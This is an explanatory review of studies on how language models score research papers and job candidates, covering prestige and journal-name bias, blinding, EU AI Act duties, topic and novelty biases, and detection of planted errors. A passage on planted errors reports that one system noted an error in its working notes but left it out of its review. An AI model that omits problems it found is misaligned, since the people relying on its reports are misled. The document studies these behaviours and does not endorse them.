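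Sajeva and Merialdo (2026) found mixed results in *Robustness and authorship bias of large language models in scientific abstracts scoring*. They attached invented CVs to 500 abstracts and the names of famous researchers to another 1,000. Four models gave each abstract ten marks from 1 to 5, for qualities such as clarity, originality and grammar. Weak CVs had the most consistent effect, lowering the marks. Famous names had significant effects less often, and strong CVs had the smallest effects. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mixtral didn't give significantly higher marks for a strong CV, and Llama 3 8B didn't give significantly lower marks for a weak one. Famous names also had less effect in computer science than in other fields.

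Many abstracts already had top marks and couldn't score higher, so Sajeva and Merialdo looked for increases among the lowest-scoring tenth of abstracts and for decreases among the highest-scoring tenth. This makes a real effect easier to detect, but it can also produce an apparent one. An abstract with nearly perfect marks has little room to rise, so any added text that makes the marks vary will tend to lower them, and the drop will look like a penalty. A neutral CV as a control would have shown how much of the effect came from this.

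### Human reviewers

Human reviewers are also swayed by names. Henry, in *Study: Peer Reviewers Swayed by Prestige*, describes an experiment by Okike and colleagues (2016), who sent 119 reviewers for an orthopaedic journal the same mock manuscript, which contained five deliberate mistakes. Half learned that the authors were two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons, and half saw no names. The first group was more likely to recommend publication. Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) found a similar preference for famous authors and institutions among computer science conference reviewers who could see the authors, compared with reviewers who couldn't.

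Huber and colleagues (2022), as summarised by Pataranutaporn and colleagues, found the largest effect. They invited 3,300 potential reviewers to judge a finance manuscript co-written by a Nobel laureate and a little-known early-career researcher. Reviewers recommended rejection 22.6% of the time when they saw only the laureate's name, 48.2% when they saw no name, and 65.4% when they saw only the junior author's name.

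Like Howell and colleagues, Huber and colleagues measured recommendations to reject, so the two sets of results can be compared. Because GPT-4o-mini rejected so few papers, odds (the chance of rejection divided by the chance of avoiding it) are a fairer comparison. The odds of rejection were 6.5 times as high with the junior author's name as with the laureate's. In the *PNAS* experiment, they were 1.08 times as high with a less prestigious university as with an elite one.

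This doesn't show that models are fairer than people, because a Nobel Prize is a much stronger signal than a job at a good university. A fair comparison would give a model the same manuscript twice, once under the laureate's name and once under the junior author's. Pataranutaporn and colleagues also point out that their own papers had already passed peer review, while Huber's was a working paper that might have needed a lot of revision, which left reviewers more room to disagree.

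Evidence on institutions alone suggests a smaller effect on human judgments. In *Bias at the Borderline* (2026), a study of real decisions at ICLR, borderline papers without an author from a top-25 institution had an acceptance rate 1.7 to 3.2 percentage points lower than those with one, before any adjustment for reviewers' scores. But these were different papers, so part of the gap could reflect differences in quality.

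### Why the results differ

The size of the effect depends heavily on how the label is presented to the model. In *PNAS* papers with invented authors, the university was one line in a long prompt. *When AI reviews science* (2026) reports an experiment that added a sentence to the model's standing instructions, saying that the paper came from a "world-leading lab" or a "lesser-known institution". Scores rose by 0.25 points with the "world-leading lab" label and fell by 0.72 with the other. Adding such a sentence is practically telling the model that prestige is relevant, so the experiment shows that a careless prompt can introduce a bias but probably overstates the effect of a university's name under a title.

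The measured effect of a name or institution also depends on how the verdict is recorded. A whole-number rating often stays the same when the probabilities behind it shift, while a ranking or an acceptance threshold can turn a small shift into a different decision. Ratings that are already high may also have no room to rise. In the revised economics study, Llama's average rating was 5.72 out of 6, even for anonymous papers. Such high scores may make penalties for obscure authors easier to detect than rewards for famous ones.

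Model size is a less convincing explanation. Sajeva and Merialdo found that their smallest model was the least swayed, and suggest that larger models may contain more information about authors and institutions. But Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B behaved almost identically in Macharla Vasu and colleagues' whole-number ratings. Famous economists' names didn't affect Claude 3.5 Haiku's verdicts, but they did affect those of Gemma 3 and GPT-4o mini. Training and tuning probably matter at least as much as size, but none of these studies varied them separately.

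The amount of text could also matter, if models use names as evidence when they have little other information. *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (2026) finds that venue has a stronger effect than affiliation when models recommend literature from titles and abstracts, and notes that full texts might reduce the bias. But the models in the experiments on *PNAS*, ICLR and economics papers still responded to names when given full texts. These models were mediocre at reading papers, so they could still have been using names as legitimate evidence.

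### Blinding

Most of these researchers recommend blinding or at least mention it as a remedy. It takes little effort, but it fails if the model can tell who wrote the paper. When Howell and colleagues removed the authors' names from the ten *PNAS* articles in their study, GPT-4o-mini still correctly identified who wrote six of them, without internet access. The articles were too recent to be in its training data, but their titles and authors already were, particularly when the work had attracted media attention.

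The model did much better here than in Thelwall's memory test, where it seldom identified even an author's university. The tasks were different, and ten articles from a famous journal are not typical. But work that gets press coverage before publication is likely to come from well-known groups, so blinding may fail most often for authors who would benefit from being recognized.

Howell and colleagues dealt with this by repeatedly rewording the titles and abstracts and asking the model who wrote them, until it could no longer identify any author. A journal could do the same, but it would then be assessing an abstract the authors didn't write. A model that can't name the author when asked might also still connect the topic and style with a particular laboratory.

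A paper's references can also reveal its authors, since researchers often cite themselves, and so can its acknowledgements. For *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), the researchers removed both sections along with the names. However, a reviewer needs the references to judge whether the work is new.

Preprints are harder to blind. Most economics papers are online before a journal reviews them, so human referees often know who wrote them, and a model with web search could find out too. An assessor who relies on blinding should turn search off and also ask the model to guess who wrote each paper in a sample, to see how often it is right. Job and fellowship applications are even harder to blind, because the publication list, including journal names, is part of what the committee is assessing.

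### An experiment on current models

The experiments on *PNAS*, ICLR, economics and transplant papers, and the one on abstracts, all used models from early 2025 or earlier. King and Worthington tested a much stronger model in 2026, and their study is the best evidence on how well models read papers. But their manuscripts were anonymous, so the best evidence on names still comes from weaker models. Stronger models could rely less on names because they read better, or they could rely more on names because they know more about who is famous.

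A better experiment would start with several hundred unpublished manuscripts of varied quality that no model has seen. Adding manuscripts would be more useful than repeating ratings, since Howell and colleagues collected about 8,000 ratings of each paper at each stage but had only ten papers. Each manuscript would appear without an author, with an unknown author at an obscure university, with an unknown author at a famous one, and with a famous author. A fifth version with a neutral sentence about the author would show how much scores change just because the prompt is longer.

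The models would see the title alone, then the abstract, then the full paper, and would have to choose the best tenth of the papers, as a panel with limited time does. Human reviewers would judge some of the same versions. Half the manuscripts would contain planted errors, to test whether a famous name makes a reviewer overlook them. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* already uses part of this design, attributing manuscripts to top institutions or invented minor ones and planting contradictions between the text, tables and figures.

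If a famous name helped a paper just as much when the model read the full text as when it read only the title, or if the model missed more errors when the paper carried a famous name, that would be strong evidence that the model had inherited and was applying the old standard.

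## Journal names in the assessment of job candidates and applicants

When a model scores a candidate instead of a paper, a journal's name can change the score a lot. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache gave four models descriptions of candidates with identical credentials, changing only the person's name, university and journal. Changing the journal from an obscure one to *Nature* raised the average score by 1.94 points out of 10. Changing the university from the University of Guayaquil, in Ecuador, to MIT raised it by 0.34, close to the small effects that universities had in the experiments on papers. This seems to be the most direct test so far of whether models do what DORA asks human assessors not to do.

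### *Nature* against an obscure journal

The experiment used 30 scenarios, six each for decisions on a graduate scholarship, a job as a research scientist, a health research grant, a business loan and a proposal to a development agency. The prompt assigned the model the role of evaluator and contained no warning about bias.

Each candidate came from MIT or Guayaquil and had published in *Nature* or in *Neutrosophic Computing and Machine Learning* (NCML), a small open-access journal. Each of the four combinations appeared under three personal names in all 30 scenarios, so the four models produced 4 × 3 × 30 × 4 = 1,440 scores. This two-by-two design makes it possible to test whether the journal matters equally for candidates from both universities.

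The middle column of this table comes from an earlier experiment in the same paper, which varied names and universities but not journals.

| Average score | Paper in *Nature* | Journal not varied | Paper in NCML |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | 7.97 | 7.76 | 6.22 |
| University of Guayaquil | 7.82 | 7.46 | 5.69 |

The journal effect is the average of the two *Nature* scores minus the average of the two NCML scores, or 7.90 − 5.96 = 1.94. It varied a lot between models:

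| Model | *Nature* instead of NCML | MIT instead of Guayaquil |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.94 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.61 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.32 | 0.10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 0.43 |

The journal effect was statistically significant for all four models, but the university effect was not significant for Claude or GPT-4o-mini. The journal effect was largest for the two newer models, Claude and Gemini. Four models are too few to establish a trend, but these results don't suggest that newer models ignore journal names.

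Even the smallest of these effects, Llama's 0.88-point drop, would matter in the fellowship case. If the 600 scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, that drop would cut a typical applicant's chance of being read from 10% to about 1.5%, by the same bell-curve calculation used for the experiments on papers. A drop of 1.94 points would cut it to less than 0.1%. But the applicant ranked 83rd had published in a respectable specialist journal, so they would probably lose less than someone who had published in NCML.

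A *Nature* paper also raised scores more for candidates from Guayaquil (2.13 points) than for candidates from MIT (1.75 points). Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache call this a "rescue effect". They suggest that a model may treat a *Nature* paper as stronger evidence of merit when it comes from an unexpected place, or that MIT candidates, whose scores were already close to 8, had less room to rise.

Compared with the scores in the middle column of the first table, *Nature* added only 0.21 points for MIT candidates and 0.36 for Guayaquil candidates, while NCML subtracted 1.54 and 1.77. By this comparison, about 85% of the journal effect is a penalty for the obscure journal, and more than half of the "rescue" comes from that penalty being larger for Guayaquil candidates. The comparison is rough because the scores come from two experiments, and the descriptions may have differed in other ways. Repeating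 the experiment with no journal named would settle the question.

### How far the result can be trusted

The first author, Leyva-Vázquez, is editor-in-chief of NCML. The authors disclose this and point out that the results reflect badly on the journal, so they had no promotional motive for choosing it. That is a fair answer, but NCML also has a much narrower scope than *Nature*, which publishes work from every science. NCML is devoted to neutrosophy, a theory Smarandache founded, and the scope printed in *Neutrosophic Computing and Machine Learning* (2026) covers neutrosophic sets, logic, probability and statistics. A model that marks down a candidate for a health research grant may therefore be reacting to an unfamiliar specialty, or a poor match with the grant, as well as to the journal's low standing.

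The two journals are also about as far apart in prestige as they could be. Hiring committees mostly compare candidates who published in journals somewhere between these two, and Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache recommend testing such journals next. Their 95% confidence interval, from 1.81 to 2.06, reflects how much the result varies between scenarios. They tested only one prestigious journal and one obscure one, so adding scenarios wouldn't show whether another pair would give a similar result. For the same reason, their finding that journals matter 5.7 times as much as universities applies only to these two journals and these two universities.

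MIT and Guayaquil differ in country as well as prestige. In another experiment, Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache separated the two effects by adding the prestigious National Autonomous University of Mexico and Framingham State University, a US university that is not prestigious. Prestige raised scores by 0.19 points and a location in the United States raised them by 0.13, so both probably contribute to the university effect. In the hiring scenarios, country had slightly more influence than prestige.

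A more basic objection is that the models never saw the candidate's paper and had only the journal's name to judge it by. The worked example with two journals showed that the name should count most when an assessor can't read the work. *Nature* papers are very likely better on average than NCML papers, so a large gap could be a sensible use of limited evidence. It could equally be exaggerated, and we can't tell which from the experiment because nobody knows how large the gap should be.

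The loan scenarios could help show whether models use *Nature* only as evidence of research ability. If they do, its effect should be much smaller there, because a journal's name is much weaker evidence that a business will repay a loan than that someone is a good scientist. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache don't report the journal effect for each kind of decision. They do report the university effect in their experiment with four universities, where prestige added 0.28 points in loan applications and 0.16 in hiring. The difference is within the margin of error, but one would not expect it from a model that used prestige only where it was relevant.

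Their evidence is weaker for the claim that models score candidates from Guayaquil less consistently, which would be a further disadvantage. Their figures show this for Claude and Llama, but GPT-4o-mini was equally consistent for both universities and Gemini was more consistent for Guayaquil. They also measure consistency by the spread of scores across 30 different scenarios, which doesn't show that the same application would get a different score on a second run.

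All four models, from four companies, used journal names in their verdicts without being asked to, which shows that they apply this norm as well as having absorbed it. The models are small or old, so the result may not hold for today's best ones. The size of the effect for ordinary journals is unknown, and the experiment does not show what would happen if the models could read the papers.

### University names in ordinary hiring

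Researchers have studied bias in corporate hiring more closely than bias in academic hiring. The corporate studies vary the candidate's university or other credentials, not journals, but they show how models treat prestige when an application contains other evidence.

In *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching*, Iso, Pezeshkpour and colleagues (2025) took 400 pairs of real job descriptions and CVs from 40 occupations and swapped the candidates' names and colleges to make 32,000 versions. Twelve models then scored how well each one fitted the job, from 1 to 10. The colleges were Ivy League universities, historically Black colleges, women's colleges and lesser-known colleges such as Eastern Michigan University. Iso and colleagues conclude that gender and racial biases have largely disappeared in newer models, but that significant biases about education remain. With Llama 3.1, for example,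 the college affected scores in about 40% of occupations, up from 20% with Llama 3.

Those percentages are the shares of occupations in which the college made any detectable difference, however small. The published effects for Llama 3.1 are all below 0.04 points out of 10, and some favour historically Black colleges over the Ivy League. The effects for GPT-4o are all zero except one, which is 0.01. The statistical method shrinks small effects towards zero, so the true effects may be somewhat larger. These figures compare the Ivy League only with women's colleges and historically Black colleges, several of which are also prestigious. Iso and colleagues give no such figures for the lesser-known colleges, although that comparison would have been the best test of prestige. Their prompt also told the models to consider educational background, so a model that did so was partly following instructions.

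Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Names Change Verdicts*, tested 11 newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, and asked for decisions instead of scores. In the hiring scenarios, the model had to decide whether to recommend a candidate for interview. They then changed either the candidate's name or a mark of prestige, such as a credential from MIT instead of a state university, and counted how often the decision flipped.

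Prestige swaps flipped 10.9% of hiring decisions (12 of about 110 pairs), and name swaps flipped 2.7% (3 of about 110). Trivial changes, such as a different punctuation mark, flipped about 5%, so only the prestige result exceeds the noise, and only slightly. A flip can go either way, so the 10.9% doesn't show how often the candidate with the better credential won.

Hiring was one of ten kinds of decision in the study. Prestige had a larger effect on investment advice, where it flipped 22.6% of decisions. In the other eight areas it flipped an average of 3.0%, which is below the noise. In university admissions, only one decision flipped (0.9%). Across all ten areas, prestige swaps flipped 2% of Claude Opus 4.6's decisions and 10% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's, though each figure comes from only about 100 pairs.

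Basu and Chakraborty also tested a remedy that a university could copy. The model fills in a form with the candidate's years of experience, skills, education and fit with the role, and a short computer program then applies fixed rules to the form to make the decision. The form does not record whether the candidate's experience was at a famous place. In hiring, the flips disappeared completely.

Elsewhere, the remedy made decisions flip more often. In admissions, the share that flipped when prestige details were swapped rose from 0.9% to 12.2%, and GPT-5.2's flip rate across all areas rose from 3.7% to 6.2%. Basu and Chakraborty attribute GPT-5.2's increase to the model filling in the form inconsistently. Fixed rules can make this worse, because one changed entry can move a candidate across the cutoff.

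If a language model assessed candidates for academic jobs by filling in a form, the influence of journal names would depend largely on the form's questions. If the model had to rate a candidate's publications as strong, average or weak, it could still base that rating on the journal names. They would probably have less influence on a question about whether other laboratories have reused the candidate's data. The university would also have to write down what it values before seeing the candidates, which reformers would probably welcome.

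None of these studies used real academic job files, and no published audit of models in academic hiring seems to have done so. The research scientist scenarios of Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache come closest. *Whose Name Comes Up?* (Sánchez-Guzmán, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) audited 43 models that recommended scholars, varying the language, location and role in the prompt. It examined which experts models name, which could affect who gets invited to apply for a post, but not how a model compares two applicants. None of these studies tested promotion cases or narrative CVs.

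### What a narrative CV would change

A narrative CV replaces the list of publications with the applicant's description of a few contributions. Templates commonly cover contributions to knowledge, the training of other researchers, the research community and society. Reformers favour the format because it directs assessors to what applicants did instead of where they published.

A narrative CV would also change the information a model receives. A conventional CV might list a paper's title followed by "*Nature*, 2024". In a narrative CV, the same applicant might write, "I showed that a cheap blood test detects the disease two years earlier, and three hospitals now use it." The model would then have a claim about what the work achieved, but not the journal's name or the length of the publication list.

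If the scores in the first table held for real applications, removing the journal's name would lower a *Nature* author's score by about 0.3 points and raise an NCML author's by about 1.7. The format would therefore mostly help people whose journals count against them, but only if the model can't learn the journal's name some other way. Applicants with a *Nature* paper have a strong incentive to mention the journal in the narrative unless the rules forbid it, and a model with web search could follow a link to the paper and find the journal.

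The university's name would usually remain when other details are left out, and a model may associate it with those details. In the invented academic CVs in *Prestige over merit*, people at elite universities more often had tenure and published in higher-impact journals.

A narrative CV also gives the model new things to respond to besides quality. Langfeldt and colleagues suggested that models largely accept a paper's claims about its own importance. If they treat applicants' claims the same way, confident writers will gain an advantage over modest ones with the same achievements, and anyone can now use a model to sound confident. A model that reads only the narrative can't check a claim that a human specialist might know is wrong, such as that a blood test works well, so a funder that adopts the format should also give the model the papers behind the main claims.

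An audit could measure how journal names and promotional language each affect a language model's scores. Researchers could take several hundred narrative CVs and write six versions of each, naming a famous journal, an ordinary one or none, in either plain or promotional language. If the promotional language raised scores more than the famous journal did, narrative CVs would have replaced one poor signal of quality with another.

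### European rules on recruitment systems

The European Union's AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk and imposes most of its duties on those it calls high-risk. Its list of high-risk uses, in *Annex III*, includes systems that filter job applications, evaluate candidates, are used for promotion decisions or determine admission to education at any level. A university that used a model to rank applicants for a lectureship would therefore normally come under these rules. Research grants are not on the list. A fellowship might count as recruitment if it comes with a job, but probably wouldn't if it only funds a project.

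These duties do not apply yet. When Coler spoke to CoARA members in June 2026, the deadline was August 2, 2026. The European Union then postponed it through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law that entered into force on July 27. The new date for recruitment and the other uses in Annex III is December 2, 2027, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* and *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

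From then on, organisations that use a high-risk system must follow its instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. They must also tell applicants that they are using the system in decisions about them, and report risks and incidents. Public authorities must also make sure the system is registered in an EU database.

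A university can't avoid these duties by leaving the final decision to a committee. In examples from its draft guidelines, the European Commission treats a tool that scores or ranks CVs as high-risk even when recruiters can overrule it, if its rankings are a main input to the decision. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* draws the same conclusion. A tool that only organises information from CVs into a searchable database is exempt. The form-filling half of Basu and Chakraborty's remedy might qualify on its own, but the complete system almost certainly would not, because it evaluates candidates.

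The rules on bias are less likely to cover journal prestige. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that the AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk systems to look for biases that could harm health and safety, damage fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. A preference for *Nature* authors isn't obviously one of these biases. A lawyer might argue that it indirectly disadvantages people of some ethnic origins, because language, cost and reviewers' networks keep many researchers from the Global South in low-impact journals, as Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache note. Without such an argument, a university could probably meet all these duties even if its model ranked candidates largely by where they had published.

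## What models reward when authors and journals are hidden

Even when authors, universities and journals are hidden, models tend to give higher scores to certain topics, recent work, longer abstracts and papers that include claims of novelty. Some of these tendencies may reflect good judgment, but others look like another narrow standard that blinding does not remove.

### Topics and methods

*Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?* covers 73,489 articles from 15 health and life science journals published by MDPI. Two open-weight models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Google's Gemma 3 27B, scored each article against the REF criteria, five times from its title and abstract and five times from its full text. The study then split the articles at the median score and identified which words were more common in each half.

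The word "virus", for example, appeared in 8.7% of the higher-scoring half and 3.2% of the lower-scoring half. Since the halves are about the same size, roughly 8.7 / (8.7 + 3.2), or 73%, of the articles that mentioned a virus scored above the median. Here is the same calculation for some other words, using GPT-OSS-120B's scores for titles and abstracts:

| Word in title or abstract | Share of articles above the median |
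|---|---|
| virus | 73% |
| novel | 66% |
| gene | 65% |
| patients | 44% |
| hospital | 30% |
| questionnaire | 25% |
| students | 18% |

Differences between journals could explain part of this pattern, since *Viruses* had the highest average score of the 15 journals. But some of the pattern appears within single journals. The word "gene" was associated with higher scores in four journals, and "patients" with lower scores in six.

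Within several journals, "national" and "cohort" were associated with higher scores, and "retrospective", "pilot" and "single-center" with lower ones. This is closer to an ordinary view of strong evidence, and most epidemiologists would broadly agree with it, although the model may be reacting to the words without checking the analysis behind them. The pattern also complicates the idea that models undervalue socially useful research. They seem to score studies of genes above studies of patients, but they also score large patient studies above small ones.

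Experts have topic preferences as well. An earlier analysis of 122,331 REF articles, cited in the topic study, found that panels tended to give lower grades to education and qualitative research. A gap between topics therefore does not prove that a model is biased, but the disagreement between the two models is better evidence. Gemma gave relatively higher scores to machine learning and randomised trials, and GPT-OSS-120B to viruses and genomes. Both used the same criteria on the same articles, so at least one of them must be biased.

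Each model also favored different kinds of articles depending on whether it was given the abstract or the full text. Articles about patients did relatively worse with the full text, so an institution that switches from abstracts to full papers may be replacing one bias with another.

### Age, country and length

Thelwall and Kurt (2024), in *Research evaluation with ChatGPT*, had ChatGPT 4o-mini score 117,650 articles from 26 fields, published in 2003, 2008, 2013, 2018 and 2023. They took the same number of articles from each journal in each year, so that journals starting or closing wouldn't affect the result. They gave the model titles and abstracts without dates, and in all 26 fields its average score was higher for articles from 2023 than for those from 2003.

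One likely reason is that a method introduced in 2003 looks routine to a model trained two decades later. That would be a reasonable assessment of the method's value today, but it would be unfair to the person who introduced it. A promotion candidate whose best work is 15 years old could score lower because other people adopted that work. Citation counts, by contrast, put recent papers at a disadvantage.

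Differences between fields were also large. Biochemistry, neuroscience and mathematics had higher average scores in every year than any other field had in any year, and veterinary research was near the bottom. A university that compared departments by raw scores would partly be rewarding them for their field. Thelwall and Kurt recommend adjusting scores for field and year, as citation analysts already do.

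Country had a less consistent effect. Articles with Canadian first authors scored higher in every field, and articles from most other large research countries also had some advantage, but those from India did not. English-speaking countries had no clear lead. Thelwall and Kurt point out that India spends little on research per person, so the gap could reflect differences in the work. However, an abstract can reveal a country even without an affiliation. For both Romania and Saudi Arabia, the MDPI sample included two journals in which articles that mentioned the country scored lower than the journal's other articles.

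Longer abstracts tended to get higher scores in all 26 fields after Thelwall and Kurt controlled for year and country. They think better journals may allow longer abstracts. Some of the lowest-scoring journals published mainly in languages other than English, and their English abstracts may have been short because they had to be translated. If so, abstract length could indicate a journal's standing and language even when its name is hidden.

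None of these effects is large. In an average field, year explained 3.6% of the variation in scores and abstract length explained 3.3%. Year, abstract length and country together explained 12%, leaving most of the variation within a field unexplained.

Writing style may be part of what models reward. Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?*, compared features of abstracts with scores from ChatGPT and from experts. For 500 articles in clinical medicine, words per sentence correlated at 0.31 with ChatGPT's scores and 0.15 with the expert's. Those expert scores came from Thelwall alone, but the pattern was similar in other health fields and in a larger sample with departmental grades.

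Highly cited papers share some of these features. Kousha and Thelwall cite a study of 4.3 million papers in which those with longer and more complex abstracts tended to be cited more. They also describe a regression across all REF fields in which ChatGPT gave higher scores to articles from higher-impact journals, even though it saw only titles and abstracts. So the scores can follow journal prestige to some extent even when the journal's name is hidden, though this may be because better journals publish better articles.

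### Novelty

Human reviewers often reject a competent paper because it adds little to earlier work. Shin, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Evaluating the Paper Reviewing Capability of Large Language Models*, tested whether models do the same. They had eight models review 676 papers that ICLR rejected between 2021 and 2024. Another model then labelled each strength and weakness as concerning validity, novelty, clarity or impact, and the researchers compared these labels with those for the human reviews.

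The F1 score measures agreement here, and is 1 when the model and the experts raise the same kinds of points about the same papers. For DeepSeek-R1, one of the better models, it was 0.95 for criticisms of validity and 0.12 for criticisms of novelty. The 0.95 partly reflects the fact that almost every review of a rejected paper questions its validity. Agreement on novelty as a strength was 0.66, so the models did discuss novelty, but they praised it and seldom found it lacking.

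The models were also lenient. Every paper in the sample had been rejected, but GPT-4o recommended rejecting only 28% of them, the highest share of any model, and o1 recommended rejecting 3%. Because the sample contained only rejected papers, the test can't measure how often the models would reject good ones.

The gap seems to have narrowed since then. *Beyond Imitation* (2026), which includes GPT-5.1, still finds that human reviewers criticise novelty more heavily than models do. But in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026), three models reviewed 300 submissions to ICLR 2026, and both the models and the human reviewers often complained of weak methodological novelty. The models complained more often about missing comparisons with existing methods. None of them reproduced the human reviewers' distinction between papers chosen for talks and those chosen for posters,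 so they may be better at finding faults than at recognising exceptional work.

Models might also score work higher because its abstract says it is new. Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?*, searched about 99,000 REF abstracts for 282 phrases that claim novelty. ChatGPT scored the 17.5% of abstracts with such a phrase 0.08 to 0.11 points higher on the four-star scale, depending on the broad area of research. In health and life sciences, the difference was 0.116 points for originality and only 0.002 for rigour.

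Kousha and Thelwall couldn't rule out that the papers claiming to be new were in fact more original, in which case the model was correctly rewarding originality. They also summarise several experiments in which researchers changed how papers were presented but not the science. These changes could shift AI review scores, though the size of the effect varied by model, and most of the papers came from machine learning and related fields.

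Grant proposals provide a little evidence in the other direction. In a study by Machado that Kousha and Thelwall describe, GPT-4o compared pairs from 139 proposals to the Austrian Science Fund and chose which to fund. The fund was more likely to finance proposals that human reviewers had rated as more novel, but GPT-4o was not more likely to choose them. If both findings hold up, a model can reward claims of novelty without rewarding what experts recognise as novel.

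### Planted errors

A model can call a paper rigorous even if rigour had no effect on its verdict. To test for an effect, researchers can put a mistake into a sound paper and see whether the review changes.

Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, made 391 flawed versions of 133 accepted papers on AI and language. In some, a conclusion claimed a result that the experiments hadn't produced. They also made 540 versions with harmless changes, such as British instead of American spelling. Reviews change a little whenever the text changes, so the harmless versions show how much change to expect when nothing is wrong. The effect of the flaws is then

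*z* = |average change for flawed versions − average change for harmless versions| / standard deviation of the change for harmless versions

They averaged *z* over three features of each review: its score, its tone and how much it discussed soundness. A simulated reviewer that detected every flaw had a *z* of 1.7. The best real system reached 0.13, and no system reacted significantly more to flaws than to harmless edits. The harmless edits still changed the reviews a lot. Depending on the system, only 27% to 57% of the distinct points in a before-and-after pair of reviews appeared in both.

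An earlier experiment in *AI-Driven Review Systems* (2024) found that scores did fall when papers contained errors, especially when the papers overclaimed. Those errors were broader, such as missing related work, and may have been easier to notice than one broken step in an argument. Newer systems still have trouble with the flaws Dycke and Gurevych tested. The best system in *ProReviewer* (2026) mentioned 27% of them, and it sometimes recorded an error in its working notes but left it out of the review.

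*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* reports equally poor results for two open-weight models on submissions to ICLR 2026. The models caught 12% of 145 planted errors, and 22% when the prompt told them to cross-check the paper's claims. Human reviewers had given clear rejects an average of 3.4 and clear accepts 6.8, but the models, reading only the text, gave every group between 7.0 and 7.2. Adding the figures raised one model's scores by 0.5 to 0.9 points, which is more than the 0.2-point range across groups.

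The same two models showed no bias towards prestigious institutions, either in their scores or in the errors they caught. This is only partly reassuring, because they did not respond to the quality of the papers either.

Stronger models do much better. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) planted errors in papers from eight subject areas, from econometrics to genomics. GPT-5.5 caught 60% of them with a single prompt and 72% inside a system that checks a paper passage by passage. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) put 100 errors into ten psychology papers, and GPT-5.5 caught 71. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), GPT-6 Astra found 77% of 717 known issues in 200 papers. These tests differ in difficulty, but the improvement over 12% is probably too large for that alone to explain.

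How rigorous a model is also depends on which one an institution buys and what it asks for. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in recent astrophysics and machine-learning papers. They gave three models either one sentence asking for a referee report or 978 lines of instructions on what to check. These are the shares of errors the models caught in astrophysics:

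| Model | One-sentence prompt | Detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% |

Gemini could find three times as many errors as it reported by default. Someone who saw only its default review might conclude that it couldn't check a paper, but it reported so few errors partly because it hadn't been asked to check. GPT-5.5 seems to check for errors as part of reviewing.

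A model can also get a high catch rate by flagging everything. One version of GPT-5.5 made 704 comments on Litvak's ten papers, and nobody checked how many were right. Zubeldia and colleagues tested for false positives on clean copies of the papers and found rates below 10% for most systems.

The officer with 600 applications needs a model that catches errors and lowers the score by a sensible amount for each one. Litvak and Zubeldia and colleagues measured error detection, not scores. In *K2-Horizon*, GPT-6 Astra both found an issue and described it correctly, including its severity, in only 42% of cases. A model that treats a fatal flaw and a small slip as equally serious could write a useful review and still rank papers badly. The average model in that paper found 50% of the problems in formal results but only 35% of the overclaims in the prose, which fits the suspicion that models are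 too willing to believe what authors say about their own work.

### Retractions and replications

Asking a model whether a paper has been retracted mostly tests its memory rather than its ability to judge rigour. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* tested three open-weight models without web access on the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted articles. In 82% to 88% of cases, the models answered that the article had not been retracted. When they answered correctly, their reasons were often wrong. They rarely made the opposite mistake, with 28 false claims of retraction for 34,070 sound articles.

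Abstracts based on invented data can read well, so even a careful human reader would miss many of them. The practical remedy is to look the paper up in a retraction database, which models don't reliably do unprompted. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) cites a study in which ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Grok used 84 of 93 retracted stem-cell articles in their answers.

Some attempts to detect bad papers use prestige as evidence. *Pub-Guard-LLM* (2025), a study of retracted biomedical articles, prompts the model to consider the reputation of the journal, the authors and their institutions. This may well improve the predictions, but it also counts against honest papers from unknown groups in minor journals.

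Studies that later failed to replicate would make a better test, because their weaknesses, such as a small sample or a barely significant result, are often visible in the text. Researchers could give a model pairs of similar papers in which only one paper's main finding replicated, and ask which paper is stronger. The replication results would have to be newer than the model's training data, or its answers could come from memorized results.

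### Openness and unusual contributions

Reformers want researchers to get credit for open practices and for more kinds of work than original, positive results in journal articles. Litvak's experiment had a discouraging result on openness. It removed two things from a paper, the details of preregistration (publishing the hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data) and the statement that the authors had reported every measure and exclusion. Readers need this information to tell whether the authors tried many analyses and published the one that worked, but none of the systems' responses included a question about it.

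This was one paper, but the systems also missed seven of Litvak's 100 errors between them, and all seven were omissions. Openness mostly consists of things that a paper should contain, so a model that reacts only to what is on the page will tend not to notice when they are missing. The REF definitions of originality, significance and rigour don't prompt it to check for them either. A funder that cares about openness should probably ask about each practice by name, given how much detailed instructions helped Gemini.

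In the topic study, words such as "qualitative", "interviews" and "thematic" were each associated with higher scores in one of the 15 journals and with lower scores in none. Questionnaires scored badly, so the model seems to penalize surveys more than qualitative research. It may even rate interview studies more favourably than REF panels do, though one journal is very little evidence.

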